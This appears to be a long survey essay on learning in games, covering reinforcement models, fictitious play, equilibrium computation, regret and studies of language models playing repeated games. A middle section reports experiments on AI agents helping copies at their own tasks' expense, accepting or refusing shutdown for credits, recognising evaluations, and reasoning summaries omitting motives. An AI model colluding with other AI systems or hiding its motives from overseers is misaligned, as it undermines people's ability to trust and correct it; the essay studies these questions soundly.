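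Roth and Erev also tried versions in which players gradually forget, or in which some of each payoff spills over to neighbouring strategies. For example, a proposer who earns 7 by demanding 7 adds 6.65 to that strategy and 0.175 each to demanding 6 and 8. These versions can end up in different places after a very long time (some of the simulations ran for a million rounds), but they made similar predictions over the period that an experiment can cover. Roth and Erev concluded that this intermediate period mattered more for describing people than the eventual limit, the focus of most of the theory.

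### What a prediction is worth

Equilibrium predicted behavior poorly in the ultimatum game, but three games are a small sample. In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium was mixed. They predicted behavior in each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a one-parameter reinforcement model predicted better than equilibrium.

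Experimenters had still chosen the games, however, and equilibrium predicted some experimenters' games much better than others'. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, therefore drew 40 games at random. In each game, two players chose between two actions. One of them won 4 cents each round, and their actions determined each player's chance of winning. Each pair played a single game 500 times. The researchers set the learning models' parameters on 30 of the games and tested the models on the other 10. Nine pairs had played each of those 10 games, in Boston, Haifa and Pittsburgh.

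With enough data, they could reject every model they tried, so they needed a measure of how useful a false model is. They asked how many people one would have to watch playing a game before their average predicted a newcomer as well as the model did. Suppose people's behaviour in a game has variance $S^2$. Even someone who knew the true average would predict a newcomer with an expected squared error of $S^2$, and estimating that average from $m$ people adds $S^2/m$. If the model's mean squared error is $M$, the two methods are equally good when $S^2 + S^2/m = M$, which gives

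$$m = \frac{S^2}{M - S^2}.$$

Erev and colleagues called this the model's equivalent number of observations. The reinforcement rule averages past payoffs instead of adding them up, and the version of fictitious play includes some randomness, which increases when payoffs vary a lot.

| | First 100 rounds | All 500 rounds | Last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning** | 37.4 | 13.6 | 12.7 |
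| **Normalised fictitious play** | 7.1 | 13.6 | 107.1 |
| **Equilibrium** | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.36 |

Over all 500 rounds, one pair's play predicted the next pair's better than equilibrium did, but the reinforcement model predicted it as well as data from more than a dozen pairs would. The 107.1 is less impressive than it looks because the formula divides by a very small number there. A squared error of 0.0390 instead of 0.0387 would have cut the figure to about 59. The evidence that the learning models predict better than equilibrium is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them. A model with five parameters fitted the first 30 games best but predicted the new games slightly worse than simpler models did.

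These were all games of pure conflict, in which players gain nothing by cooperating. In their reply to Shoham and colleagues, Erev and Roth suggested where else such models should work. In their "foresight-free" models, an agent ignores how its choices affect what others do later. That assumption is poor for two people who meet repeatedly, but reasonable for one of thousands of drivers choosing a route. Drivers can also learn from each other's journeys, so they have less need to experiment.

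The models are less accurate when people see only the results of their own choices. They predict that someone who has a bad experience with an option will avoid it and never find out that it is usually fine. People do this much less than predicted, apparently because they can tell when exploring is worthwhile. Erev and Roth admitted that their models might offer little insight into human thinking, but valued them for predicting behaviour.

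Fudenberg and Levine considered matching experimental data round by round only a narrow part of prediction. A government designing an auction, for example, needs to know whether bidding will settle into an equilibrium, and which one, more than how bidders will behave in a particular round. In the random games, play seems to move somewhat closer to equilibrium with practice, but slowly. Fudenberg and Levine also warned that many plausible learning models behave alike in simple settings, so the usual data may not be enough to distinguish them. This problem matters much more for predicting what will happen when the game changes than for predicting play in similar games.

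### When the circle is harmless

Sandholm's remark that the descriptive agenda is "in a way, circular" applies to this research. Researchers use a learning model to explain how people play, and they believe the model because people play that way. If they use the same data for both steps, the model's success shows only that they chose its parameters well.

Roth and Erev took each country's starting propensities from the way people there had first played. Their model therefore couldn't explain the initial differences between countries, which they said they were content to leave unexplained, but later rounds could still have differed from the simulations. The random games separated fitting from testing more strictly, because the people whose play tested the models had played different games from the people whose play supplied the parameters. Used this way, the circle is harmless and even useful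 because it lets researchers verify a learning model, which is the benefit Sandholm saw. When a prediction fails, the researcher changes the model and then needs new data to test the new version.

Circular explanation is a bigger problem when a model allows any motive. If a responder turns down an offer of 100 tokens, we can say that she dislikes unfairness, and if she accepts, that she doesn't mind it. Neither statement explains anything until it predicts some other choice. McAvoy and colleagues' fairness explanation passed such a test, because the difference it was meant to explain disappeared once people knew they were playing a computer.

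### Evolution as a description

Evolutionary game theory offers a different kind of descriptive model, one of a population instead of a single learner. Its central equation is the replicator equation,

$$\dot{x}_a = x_a\,(u_a - \bar{u}),$$

where $x_a$ is the share of the population using strategy $a$, $u_a$ is the average payoff to that strategy and $\bar{u}$ is the average over everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if a share $x$ of the population cooperates, cooperators average $3x$ and defectors average $1 + 4x$. Defectors are ahead by $1 + x$ whatever the value of $x$, so cooperation dies out. Danieli's re-matched players moved in that direction, although some of them still cooperated at the end. The fixed pairs went the other way.

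Tuyls and Parsons considered this approach descriptive because it drops the classical assumption that players are perfectly rational and know everything about the game. Its agents improve by trial and error, as real ones do. But dropping an unrealistic assumption does not show that the remaining ones are true. Tuyls and Parsons also plotted two Q-learners playing a coordination game and found that they followed the paths given by the replicator equation. Fudenberg and Levine cite a similar result for a simple form of reinforcement learning, and add that a population can change in much the same way when people copy their more successful neighbours.

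These mathematical results give a reason to try the equation on people who learn by reinforcement or imitation, but they don't show whether traders in a market do either. To find out, a researcher would need to know which strategies the traders consider, whose profits they can see and how quickly they switch. Matching the overall share of traders using each strategy isn't enough, because several different individual rules would produce similar shares.

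### From models of people to models as subjects

Machine learning gave researchers more elaborate artificial agents to study. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of reinforcement learners in simple video games. In one game, both agents collected apples and could shoot a beam that temporarily removed the other. The agents learned to shoot more when apples were scarce. Cooperating or defecting in these games was a pattern of behaviour over time rather than a single choice. The results may also be relevant to human conflict over resources, but unlike Roth and Erev, Leibo and colleagues did not compare their agents with people playing the same game, so the study did not establish how well the agents described human behaviour.

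Researchers use language models in this way too. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) copies the set-up of an earlier human experiment, with 100 rounds, choices labelled blue and yellow, and no mention of the game's name in case the models recognise it. Each model's prompt includes the results of its previous rounds. The paper judges the models by how closely they resemble the human players.

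Erev and Roth note that people tend to underweight rare events when they learn the odds by experience, and often overweight them when they read a description of the odds. A language model that reads a payoff table in its prompt is more like the people who read a description, at least in the early rounds. This difference between the model and people who learn by experience may be hard to remove.

The alternative is to study language models for their own sake. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round, two-action games against each other and against simple fixed strategies. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, after its opponent defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, much as Grim would. It did badly in a game like the one about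 the opera and the football match, because it failed to take turns with an opponent that alternated. Asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved its coordination, and in the journal version this also helped when it played with people.

The study describes three language models and would be wrong only if they behaved differently from its description under the stated conditions, whether or not they resemble people. It does not establish why GPT-4 played as it did, and different reasons would lead to different behaviour in other settings.

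Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to explain by experiment incidents in which OpenAI's agents had helped one another, sometimes at the apparent expense of their own tasks. An agent might do this because it values the group's success or expects something in return, or it might help a copy only because they share a goal. If the copy's interests conflict with the agent's own, an agent that values the group's success should keep helping, while one that helps only because of a shared goal should stop.

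The researchers told each language model that it lived on a platform where it had to earn credits and pay 10 credits per round for computing, and that it would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose among packages that gave different credits or tasks to itself and another model. The researchers varied the description of the other model, which could be the chooser's own "continuation", a "fork" of it, a model with similar goals, or one that spent its spare credits on video games. In the baseline condition, the other model would not learn of the choice. In a second condition, future partners would see it. In a third, the prompt described an evaluation that would run many times and score the model by its average credits.

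| | GPT Sol 5.6 | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Weighs the other's credits equally for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and less for the rest | Some willingness to keep any partner running | Weighs nearly every partner's credits equally with its own |
| **Choices made public** | More generous with credits and tasks | More generous to less similar partners | Little change |
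| **Repeated evaluation** | Much less cooperative | Less cooperative | Favours its own copies |

The middle row is the most informative. Publicity changes what a model can gain from a good reputation but not who its partner is, so the first two models' extra generosity suggests they acted partly for future benefit. Fable's cooperation hardly depended on publicity, and Perrault and Wilder concluded that it came mostly from other sources. A researcher who had run only the baseline could have put Fable's cooperation and Sol's treatment of its continuation in the same category.

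Perrault and Wilder have weaker evidence for unselfish motives in Sol. Sol would often accept its own shutdown if its continuation received 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork did, even though the prompt described the two identically apart from that word. They infer that Sol valued a partner it saw as close to itself. But "continuation" may have suggested that the partner *was* Sol, in which case the choice was not a sacrifice. They acknowledge that the distinction between self and other is unclear for such systems, and this experiment does not clarify it.

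The models' written reasoning was only partly helpful. Perrault and Wilder checked whether the relevant motive, such as reputation, appeared in the reasoning when a model's behaviour changed. It usually did for GLM, whose full reasoning they could read. For Sol they had only summaries, which contained little or no sign of several clear changes in behaviour.

### From a matrix game to a deployed system

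A language model that cooperates in every round of a prisoner's dilemma may not cooperate when a company has it negotiate with suppliers or share computing time with other agents. People who study human behaviour take a similar risk when they generalise from the laboratory to the market. Erev and Roth defended doing so on two grounds: the same simple model fitted a wide range of experiments, and laboratory results largely matched behaviour in the field where they could compare the two.

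The first of those grounds is weak for language models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts for the same ten-round game. Both use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and tell the model to maximise points. One names the prisoner's dilemma and offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other leaves out the name and asks the model whether to cooperate "fairly" or to exploit the other person "for personal gain". A system trained on human writing may well respond differently to the two prompts, even though the payoffs are identical. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes routine checks for such effects, and its own tests vary both the framing and how the prompt records earlier rounds.

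*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates the size of one such effect. Across three language models and four games, presenting the game as sharing between friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with presenting it as business. This figure is recalculated from published rates, which the study had to reconstruct, and already includes a cautious adjustment of 30%. The exact size is uncertain, but an effect close to it would outweigh many of the differences researchers report between games.

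Less obvious details can also matter. In the main experiment of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the cooperative action was labelled A and came first in the instructions in all four games, so a model that tended to pick the first option would have looked cooperative. The experiment did not swap the labels or the order, which the paper describes as an unresolved question.

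The models still respond to incentives in an orderly way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave language models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor made no qualitative difference, but when cooperation brought the partner a larger benefit at the same cost, the models began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity. This pattern held across the representative set of models tested. It supports a prediction about how cooperation will *change* when the benefits do, which is easier to defend than a prediction of how much a model will cooperate in a new setting. Psychologists make useful predictions about people even though people are also sensitive to wording, as the patients and physicians choosing between cancer treatments were.

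A finding about one model is also weak evidence about another, since Perrault and Wilder's three systems received the same descriptions and behaved differently. We can infer little from GPT-4's refusal to forgive a defection about Claude Fable 5.1, which gave up its own place on the platform to keep most partners running. A company that replaces the model behind its negotiating agent would have to test the new one.

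Perrault and Wilder are cautious about their own results for much the same reasons. They think current models lack firm dispositions in this area, and that a different framing or role could change the models' behaviour dramatically. They expect models to become more consistent, because developers who want agents to work on their own for long periods have an incentive to make them so. Meanwhile, they want evidence on when simple tests predict behaviour in more realistic ones, which is Erev and Roth's second ground.

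A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Perrault and Wilder looked for mentions of this in the models' reasoning and explanations. GLM referred to the situation as a test or simulation in 19% of baseline responses and in 46% when the prompt said that it was an evaluation. Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses, even though some of the prompts had said this. The lack of such a mention is therefore poor evidence that a model believed the game was real.

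## Equilibrium as something to compute, predict or require

Researchers have used convergence theorems from the theory of learning in games to calculate equilibria, to argue that real players will reach one, and to recommend learning rules to self-interested agents. Much of this theory does not describe any particular players, and each of these uses requires more than the theorems establish.

### Calculating an equilibrium

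In rock-paper-scissors, a player using fictitious play throws paper against an opponent who has played rock twice, paper twice and scissors once. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper has an expected payoff of 0.2, compared with 0 for scissors and −0.2 for rock.

Two fictitious players can also play each other, both starting from that record and both repeating their last throw when two throws look equally good. They throw paper twice, then scissors 6 times, rock 9, paper 12 and scissors 15, and each later run is three throws longer than the one before. After 974 rounds, each player's record is 33.3% rock, 36.0% paper and 30.7% scissors, close to the equilibrium of one third each. An opponent who knew only those percentages could win about 0.027 points per round. But the last 75 throws were all paper, and an opponent who noticed the runs could win nearly every round.

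Someone calculating an equilibrium wants the percentages and can ignore the runs. They still need to know how large the error is when they stop, and why they should use this method instead of another. In rock-paper-scissors there is no good reason to use it, because linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, directly solves any two-player zero-sum game whose payoff table is small enough to write down.

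Sandholm's exceptions were games with unknown rules and games for which nobody has a direct algorithm. Very large games are another. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with seven players and 21 actions each, whose payoff table has over 12 billion entries. The group, at DeepMind, approximated an equilibrium without storing the table by looking up payoffs only when the calculation needed them. For still larger games they use methods derived from fictitious play. One of these, policy-space response oracles, starts with a few strategies and calculates an equilibrium among them. It then trains a neural network to do well against that mixture, adds the network to the strategies and repeats. Gemp and colleagues report that such methods perform well with approximate best replies, although the guarantees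 no longer hold.

Poker is the best-known success in computing equilibria. By 2006 Shoham and colleagues could cite poker programs that had benefited from approximate equilibria of simplified versions of the game. Later programs used counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly adjusts the strategy at each decision point according to what the other actions would have earned, and averages the strategies over time. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of it on two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their strategy was so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show it could be beaten.

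Two-player poker is also an unusually favourable case because it is zero-sum. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average over both seats, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium strategies carry no such guarantee in games with more players or partly shared interests. Gemp and colleagues treat equilibrium in those games as a guide that may not fully determine how to play.

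### Why Q-learning worked better in some games

Zero-sum games have another convenient property, which helps explain the mixed record of Q-learning. A Q-learner has to put a single number on the value of the next state. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same payoff, and that payoff is also the most the player can guarantee itself. In 1994 Michael Littman used this in minimax-Q, which sets the value of a state $s$ to

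$$V_1(s) = \max_{p}\,\min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} p(a_1)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2).$$

Here $p$ is the first player's mixture of actions. For each mixture, the formula finds the opponent's most damaging reply, then picks the mixture for which that reply does the least harm. In rock-paper-scissors the resulting value is zero. The learner needs only its own estimates, since the opponent's are the same numbers with the sign reversed. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved that minimax-Q converges to the correct values in every zero-sum game, as long as the players never stop exploring and their step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

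In a team game, each state also has a single value, which is the value of the best joint action. If two joint actions are equally good, the players may fail to pick the same one, but they agree on what the state is worth.

Mixed-motive games have neither property, so Nash-Q had three candidate values in the game of chicken. Later proposals worked around this problem but did not solve it. Littman's Friend-or-Foe Q-learning uses the team formula in some games and the minimax formula in others. Greenwald and colleagues' CE-Q uses a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring it. A game can have many correlated equilibria, so CE-Q also needs a rule for selecting one. In their 2003 survey, Shoham and colleagues asked why anyone would use learning for coordination if the players first needed an "oracle" to coordinate them.

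They also doubted that a stage-game equilibrium was relevant even when there was only one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.75, for example, Nash-Q would value the game at 4 for each player, the discounted total from permanent mutual defection. Two Grim players are also in equilibrium, and they get 12 each. Nash-Q cannot find that equilibrium because it solves one round's payoff table at a time, while Grim's threat depends on the history of play.

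### Predicting what players will do

Economists had a different use for convergence theorems. If people who follow simple rules end up in equilibrium, an economist has some reason to use equilibrium in models of markets. Shoham and colleagues questioned this with the example of a 2005 rock-paper-scissors tournament in Toronto. Andrew Bergel, a local lawyer, beat 494 other entrants and said that he read his competitors' minds and didn't plan his throws before meeting them. Shoham and colleagues remarked that an entrant who randomised, as equilibrium play requires, would not have won, and that equilibrium players never win such tournaments.

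They offered this partly as entertainment but meant the warning seriously. A repeated game has far more strategies than anybody could consider. They still expected equilibrium to be informative when the stage game is simple and the players repeat it many times. They thought two people who played rock-paper-scissors for long enough would probably approach equilibrium, and that computer programs would be especially likely to because they can randomise easily.

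Fudenberg and Levine objected that what matters is whether the population as a whole resembles equilibrium, not how the winner played. A player who randomises equally has an even chance in any match that produces a winner, so in a straight knockout with 495 entrants that player would have about a one in 500 chance of winning the tournament. If every entrant had randomised, one of them would still have won. Suppose instead that a third of the entrants always throw rock, a third paper and a third scissors. A friend could predict any of them perfectly, but in a single throw against a stranger no strategy has an expected payoff above zero.

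To show that the Toronto players were out of equilibrium, one would have to find a strategy with a better expected result against that population. This would take a record of throws from many matches, which the story of the winner doesn't provide. If Bergel could read his opponents, a better strategy existed, but a single tournament victory is weak evidence that he could.

This is a better test, but a population can pass it while its play is still changing. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) discuss an experiment by Morgan and colleagues on a game in which smoothed fictitious play predicts endless cycling. Averaged over people and rounds, play looked remarkably close to equilibrium. Cycling could produce this result, because the average of a cycle can lie near an equilibrium that the players never reach. The experimenters also found some evidence that choices were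 correlated over time, as they would be in a cycle. Researchers therefore have to look at the order of choices as well as their frequencies.

Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, had already objected to convergence theorems that look only at frequencies. One of their examples resembles the choice between opera and football, with an evening together worth 2 to the person who prefers the event and 1 to the other. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two thirds of the time and gets an average of 2/3 per evening. Two players who use fictitious play and start with identical beliefs match these frequencies in the long run, so they converge to equilibrium by the traditional definition, but they never meet and always get nothing, much like the pair in Vidal's game.

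Fudenberg and Kreps did not believe that people would overlook such a striking pattern. They proposed a stricter standard, which requires the probabilities a player intends to use in each round to converge themselves. To explain how this could happen, they assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly and randomly from round to round, and that only that player sees the changes. Under this assumption, they proved that any rule close enough to fictitious play meets the stricter standard with probability one in two-player games where each player has two actions and the only equilibrium is mixed.

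Fictitious play assumes that players ignore how their actions affect what others will do later, and this still has to be checked for people. Fudenberg and Kreps called it "fairly unsavory" to combine that assumption with repeated play against the same opponent. They found the assumption more plausible where thousands of people play and the same two rarely meet again. Danieli's re-matched players were closer to that situation than the fixed pairs were, and their cooperation fell much as the simple rules predicted.

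### Limits on what simple rules can reach

People usually don't know each other's payoffs, so a general explanation of how they reach equilibrium should not rely on that knowledge. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell called a learning process *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments can depend on what the other players do but not on their payoff functions. Fictitious play is uncoupled, while Nash-Q is not, because it needs estimates of everyone's rewards.

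Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. As Fudenberg and Levine describe it, the theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that do not change during play. It rules out a guarantee for all games, so it is consistent with the proofs that fictitious play converges in zero-sum games.

The result changes if players can experiment at random and remember enough. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) showed that if a game has a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, remembering the last two rounds is enough for play to converge to such an equilibrium with probability one. Under one rule that works, each player repeats their action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best reply, and otherwise chooses at random.

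There is no such guarantee when players remember only one round. For play to stay at an equilibrium, a player who is already making a best reply must repeat it, without knowing whether the others are making best replies too. In some two-player games, every combination of actions outside the equilibrium has one player making a best reply, so only one player changes action at a time and they never reach the equilibrium. If players remember two rounds, a player making a best reply can see that play has changed and start searching as well.

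This is more a search procedure than a plausible account of learning. Suppose ten players have two actions each and one of the 1,024 combinations is an equilibrium. All ten have to play that combination by chance twice in a row, which takes roughly a million rounds on average. The guarantee also doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, which has no pure equilibrium.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young developed randomized learning rules that also reach mixed equilibria, in a probabilistic sense. In their 2006 version, a player follows one strategy but tries alternatives at rare, random times. If an alternative does much better, the player picks a new strategy at random, not necessarily the one that did better. Fudenberg and Levine found Foster and Young's earlier rule artificial and this one more plausible. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) surveys which forms of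 learning lead to Nash equilibrium and which lead only to weaker kinds of equilibrium or to none. Young explains that the underlying difficulty is that learning about another learner changes what one is trying to learn.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) moves this boundary for deterministic rules by letting players track additional variables while remaining uncoupled. In an earlier rule by Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan, such a variable follows the opponent's average behaviour with a delay, and the gap between the two indicates which way the opponent is moving. The player can then reply to where the opponent is heading, which damps the cycles that keep ordinary fictitious play from converging. The standard replicator equation cannot converge to a mixed equilibrium, but the 2025 paper proves that versions with additional variables can. It also extends this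 result to players who use different kinds of rule.

The 2003 theorem still holds, because it covers only rules without such variables, but it is now a weaker reason to think that players who know only their own payoffs cannot learn a mixed equilibrium. The new result does not provide one rule that works in every game, and it is not evidence that people extrapolate in this way.

### Requiring the rules themselves to be in equilibrium

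A self-interested agent might have no reason to use a convergent rule in the first place. Both Shoham and colleagues and Fudenberg and Kreps use this game to make the point:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player earns more from Down whatever the column player does. If both players use fictitious play, they therefore converge to Down and Left, the only equilibrium, where the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. But if the row player always chooses Up, a column player who uses fictitious play will come to expect Up and switch to Right, and the row player will then get 3 per round. A patient row player therefore gains by giving up fictitious play, so the two players' learning rules are not in equilibrium with each other, even though the actions they produce converge to an equilibrium.

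Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, argued that designers of artificial agents should care about the second kind of equilibrium, because different people build different agents and choosing a learning rule is a move in a game against the other designers. They called their approach normative, in the same sense as the 2007 list.

Their definition applies to two agents who repeatedly play a game without knowing its payoffs at the start. If both follow their assigned rules, each must soon earn on average nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If one departs from its rule, any gain from doing so must soon shrink to almost nothing. Both conditions must hold in every game in the class being considered. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required. Theorists who study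 how people learn can accept slower learning, but a designer wants an agent that learns quickly.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such rules exist for repeated games if each agent can see the other's actions and payoffs. If each agent has two actions, A and B, the first plays A, A, B, B while the second plays A, B, A, B. After these four rounds, both know the whole payoff table. They then calculate an equilibrium, using a shared procedure to choose if there are several, and play it from then on. If one agent departs from these steps, the other tries to keep the deviator's payoff as low as possible. At first it assumes that any combination of actions it hasn't seen would give the deviator nothing. Whenever that turns out to be wrong, it fills in another cell of the table, and since the number of cells is limited, the punishment soon takes effect.

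If an agent cannot see the other's payoffs, the guarantee can fail. In one of their examples, the first agent's own payoffs are the same in two possible games, so it cannot tell which game it is in. The only equilibrium in the first game gives the agents 6 and 9. The only equilibrium in the other is a different pair of actions, which gives them 1 and 500. In the first game, the second agent can behave as if they were in the other. It then gets 10 instead of 9, and the first agent gets 1 instead of 6. No pair of rules can prevent this and also do well in both games.

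Fudenberg and Kreps rejected this whole agenda, complaining that it assumes what economists want to explain. Fudenberg and Levine later reasoned that learning rules could be in equilibrium in some larger game only if the players somehow started with rules that fit together, and there is no reason to expect that they would.

This objection seems right when applied to a theory of how people reach equilibrium, but Brafman and Tennenholtz can reply that they were not offering one. They suggest imagining a mediator who proposes algorithms to the designers but cannot force anyone to use them. The designers don't need to discover matching rules by themselves, and the proof shows that each has a reason to accept the proposal if the others do. On this view, the equilibrium condition tests whether a recommendation is compatible with the designers' self-interest. Whether they would in fact adopt it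 is a separate, descriptive question.

Part of the objection still holds, however, because the designers need to receive the same proposal. Each Nash equilibrium of the stage game can be the basis for a different pair of rules, and another version uses side payments to reach the highest total payoff. If two designers pick incompatible rules, each agent will mistake the other's opening moves for a deviation and start punishing it. The punishing rule ignores the punisher's own payoff, so both agents may do badly for as long as the punishment continues.

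## Designing an agent that does well against others

Brafman and Tennenholtz's mediator helps only if the other designers accept the proposal. A designer who can't count on that still has to choose a learning rule, and the right choice depends on which agents the designer controls and what they are for.

Suppose a warehouse robot pulls into a side aisle so that three others can pass. This is good behaviour if one company owns all the robots and wants to maximise total deliveries. That company has the cooperative prescriptive aim, which Shoham and colleagues describe as distributed control, in which each robot decides locally and adapts to the others but all receive the same reward. If each robot instead belongs to a different supplier that cares only about its own deliveries, each supplier has the non-cooperative aim, and the robot that pulled over has wasted its time.

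Tuyls and Parsons expected the two aims to merge, partly because resources are scarce. The systems that engineers build rarely have enough resources to achieve every agent's goals, so agents that need each other's help also compete. Work on either aim alone therefore deals with only part of the problem, though they accepted that studying one part is reasonable.

They were right about the systems, but raising an agent's own score and raising the group's total can still conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches to defecting against a constant cooperator raises its own score from 3 to 5 and lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5. A designer who wants both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Tuyls and Parsons themselves leaned towards the individual agent, placing the core of the field where computation, description and the pursuit of individual reward overlap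 and leaving out the team agenda.

### Teaching an opponent

An agent among independent learners can affect what the others learn. Shoham and colleagues illustrated this with the game in which fictitious play led to Down and Left. Up always earns the row player 1 point less than Down, but a row player who keeps choosing it can teach the column player to choose Right. The row player then earns 3 instead of 2, and the column player earns 2 instead of 1.

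Teaching the column player to play Right lowers the row player's payoff at first. Suppose the column player uses fictitious play and has already seen 100 rounds of Down. It gets 2 for Right against Up, 1 for Left against Down and otherwise nothing, so it will switch to Right once Up accounts for more than a third of the rounds it has seen, which takes 51 rounds of Up. The row player loses 1 point in each of those rounds and gains 1 in each round afterwards, so it breaks even after 102 rounds and should stay with Down if the game will end sooner.

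The row player can earn even more by exploiting the column player. Once the column player has switched to Right, Down earns the row player 4, and the column player will keep choosing Right as long as Up makes up more than a third of the row player's past moves. A row player who chooses Up only slightly more often than that averages almost 3.67 per round. The column player averages about 0.67, less than the 1 it got before the row player started teaching it.

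Stone pointed out that teaching, unlike learning, assumes that the other agent is a learner. If the column player always chooses Left, a row player who keeps choosing Up gets 1 per round instead of 2. Two teachers can do even worse. In Stone's example, two "bully" agents play chicken, and both dare in every round because each expects the other to learn to yield. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 0 per round, when either could have had 1 by yielding.

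### Regret and what it leaves out

The most widely used standard for a self-interested learner is regret. If the agent has chosen actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and its opponent $b_1,\dots,b_T$, the agent's regret is

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R(a,b_t)-R(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $R$ is the agent's payoff. A learning rule has *no regret* if this total, divided by $T$, falls to zero or below in the long run against every possible opponent. One simple rule of this kind, regret matching, calculates the regret for each action separately and chooses among those with positive regret in proportion to its size.

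Regret is a sensible standard against an opponent that ignores what the agent does, such as a machine that throws rock half the time. It goes wrong when the opponent responds to the agent, because the formula changes the agent's actions but not the opponent's. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, the agent has 300 points. Constant defection against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the agent has a regret of 200. But if the agent had constantly defected, tit-for-tat would have cooperated once and then defected 99 times, and the agent would have earned 104.

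We can also calculate regret with tit-for-tat responding to each alternative plan. The best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302.

| Agent's play against tit-for-tat, 100 rounds | Points | Ordinary regret | Regret if tit-for-tat can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 300 | 200 | 2 |
| **Regret matching, after opening with cooperation** | 106 | 2 | 196 |
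| **Always defect** | 104 | 0 | 198 |

The two measures rank these agents in opposite orders. Regret matching does badly because a single cooperative move gives it positive regret for not having defected, and it then defects for the rest of the game. Its regret never exceeds 2, so it passes the test. The two measures also disagree in the teaching example. A row player that has taught the column player to choose Right gets 3 in every round, but has a regret of 1 for each round in which it chose Up.

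The special issue also contained a defence of no-regret learning, *A hierarchy of prescriptive goals for multiagent learning*. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman started from a symmetry between the problem and the solution. The best way to learn depends on what the other agents do, and those agents may be learners with the same problem. Regret minimisation breaks this symmetry by assuming nothing about the opponent. They acknowledged that this limits what it can guarantee, and proposed a hierarchy of goals that begins with basic regret minimisation and moves towards the payoffs that agents could guarantee while also guaranteeing convergence to an equilibrium. Basic regret minimisation has the tit-for-tat problem. A higher goal could have it too if the equilibrium is that of the stage game, because in the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection.

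Gordon found a practical use for the limited guarantee. A no-regret learner gets at least its *safety value*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If a system's designers can make everyone's safety value high, any collection of no-regret learners will do reasonably well in it, and the designers don't need to know in advance which algorithms the learners use. But in Gordon's example of a couple choosing between opera and football, the safety values are so low that two people who get no more than that are together slightly less than half the time, which is worse than if each tossed a separate coin to pick an event.

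No regret is easier to defend as a minimum than as a goal. It is also more reasonable in a large population, where one agent's choices barely affect what the others do next. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) traces the idea of no regret to game theorists' interest in such populations. *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) makes explicit the underlying assumption that each player ignores how opponents might react to its choices.

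### Regret against opponents who respond

The obvious fix is to compare the agent with strategies instead of single actions, and to let the opponent respond to them. Chang and Kaelbling (2005), in *Hedged learning*, showed that the number of strategies quickly becomes unmanageable. If both players have two actions and a strategy can depend on the last round, there are 16 deterministic strategies. If it can depend on the last two rounds, there are 65,536, and with three rounds there are about 18 billion billion. The agent also can't evaluate a strategy from one round of play, because it has to follow the strategy long enough for the opponent to react.

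Their solution was to guess what kinds of opponent are likely and give the agent a learning algorithm suited to each. A supervising algorithm tries these out, increasingly favours those that have earned the most, and keeps the game's simple actions as a fallback. For example, the designer might expect an opponent that cooperates only after the agent has cooperated several times in a row. A model that counts up to four consecutive cooperative moves is enough to learn the best reply if the opponent requires four or fewer. If the opponent requires five, the model fails because it can't distinguish a fourth cooperative move from a fifth.

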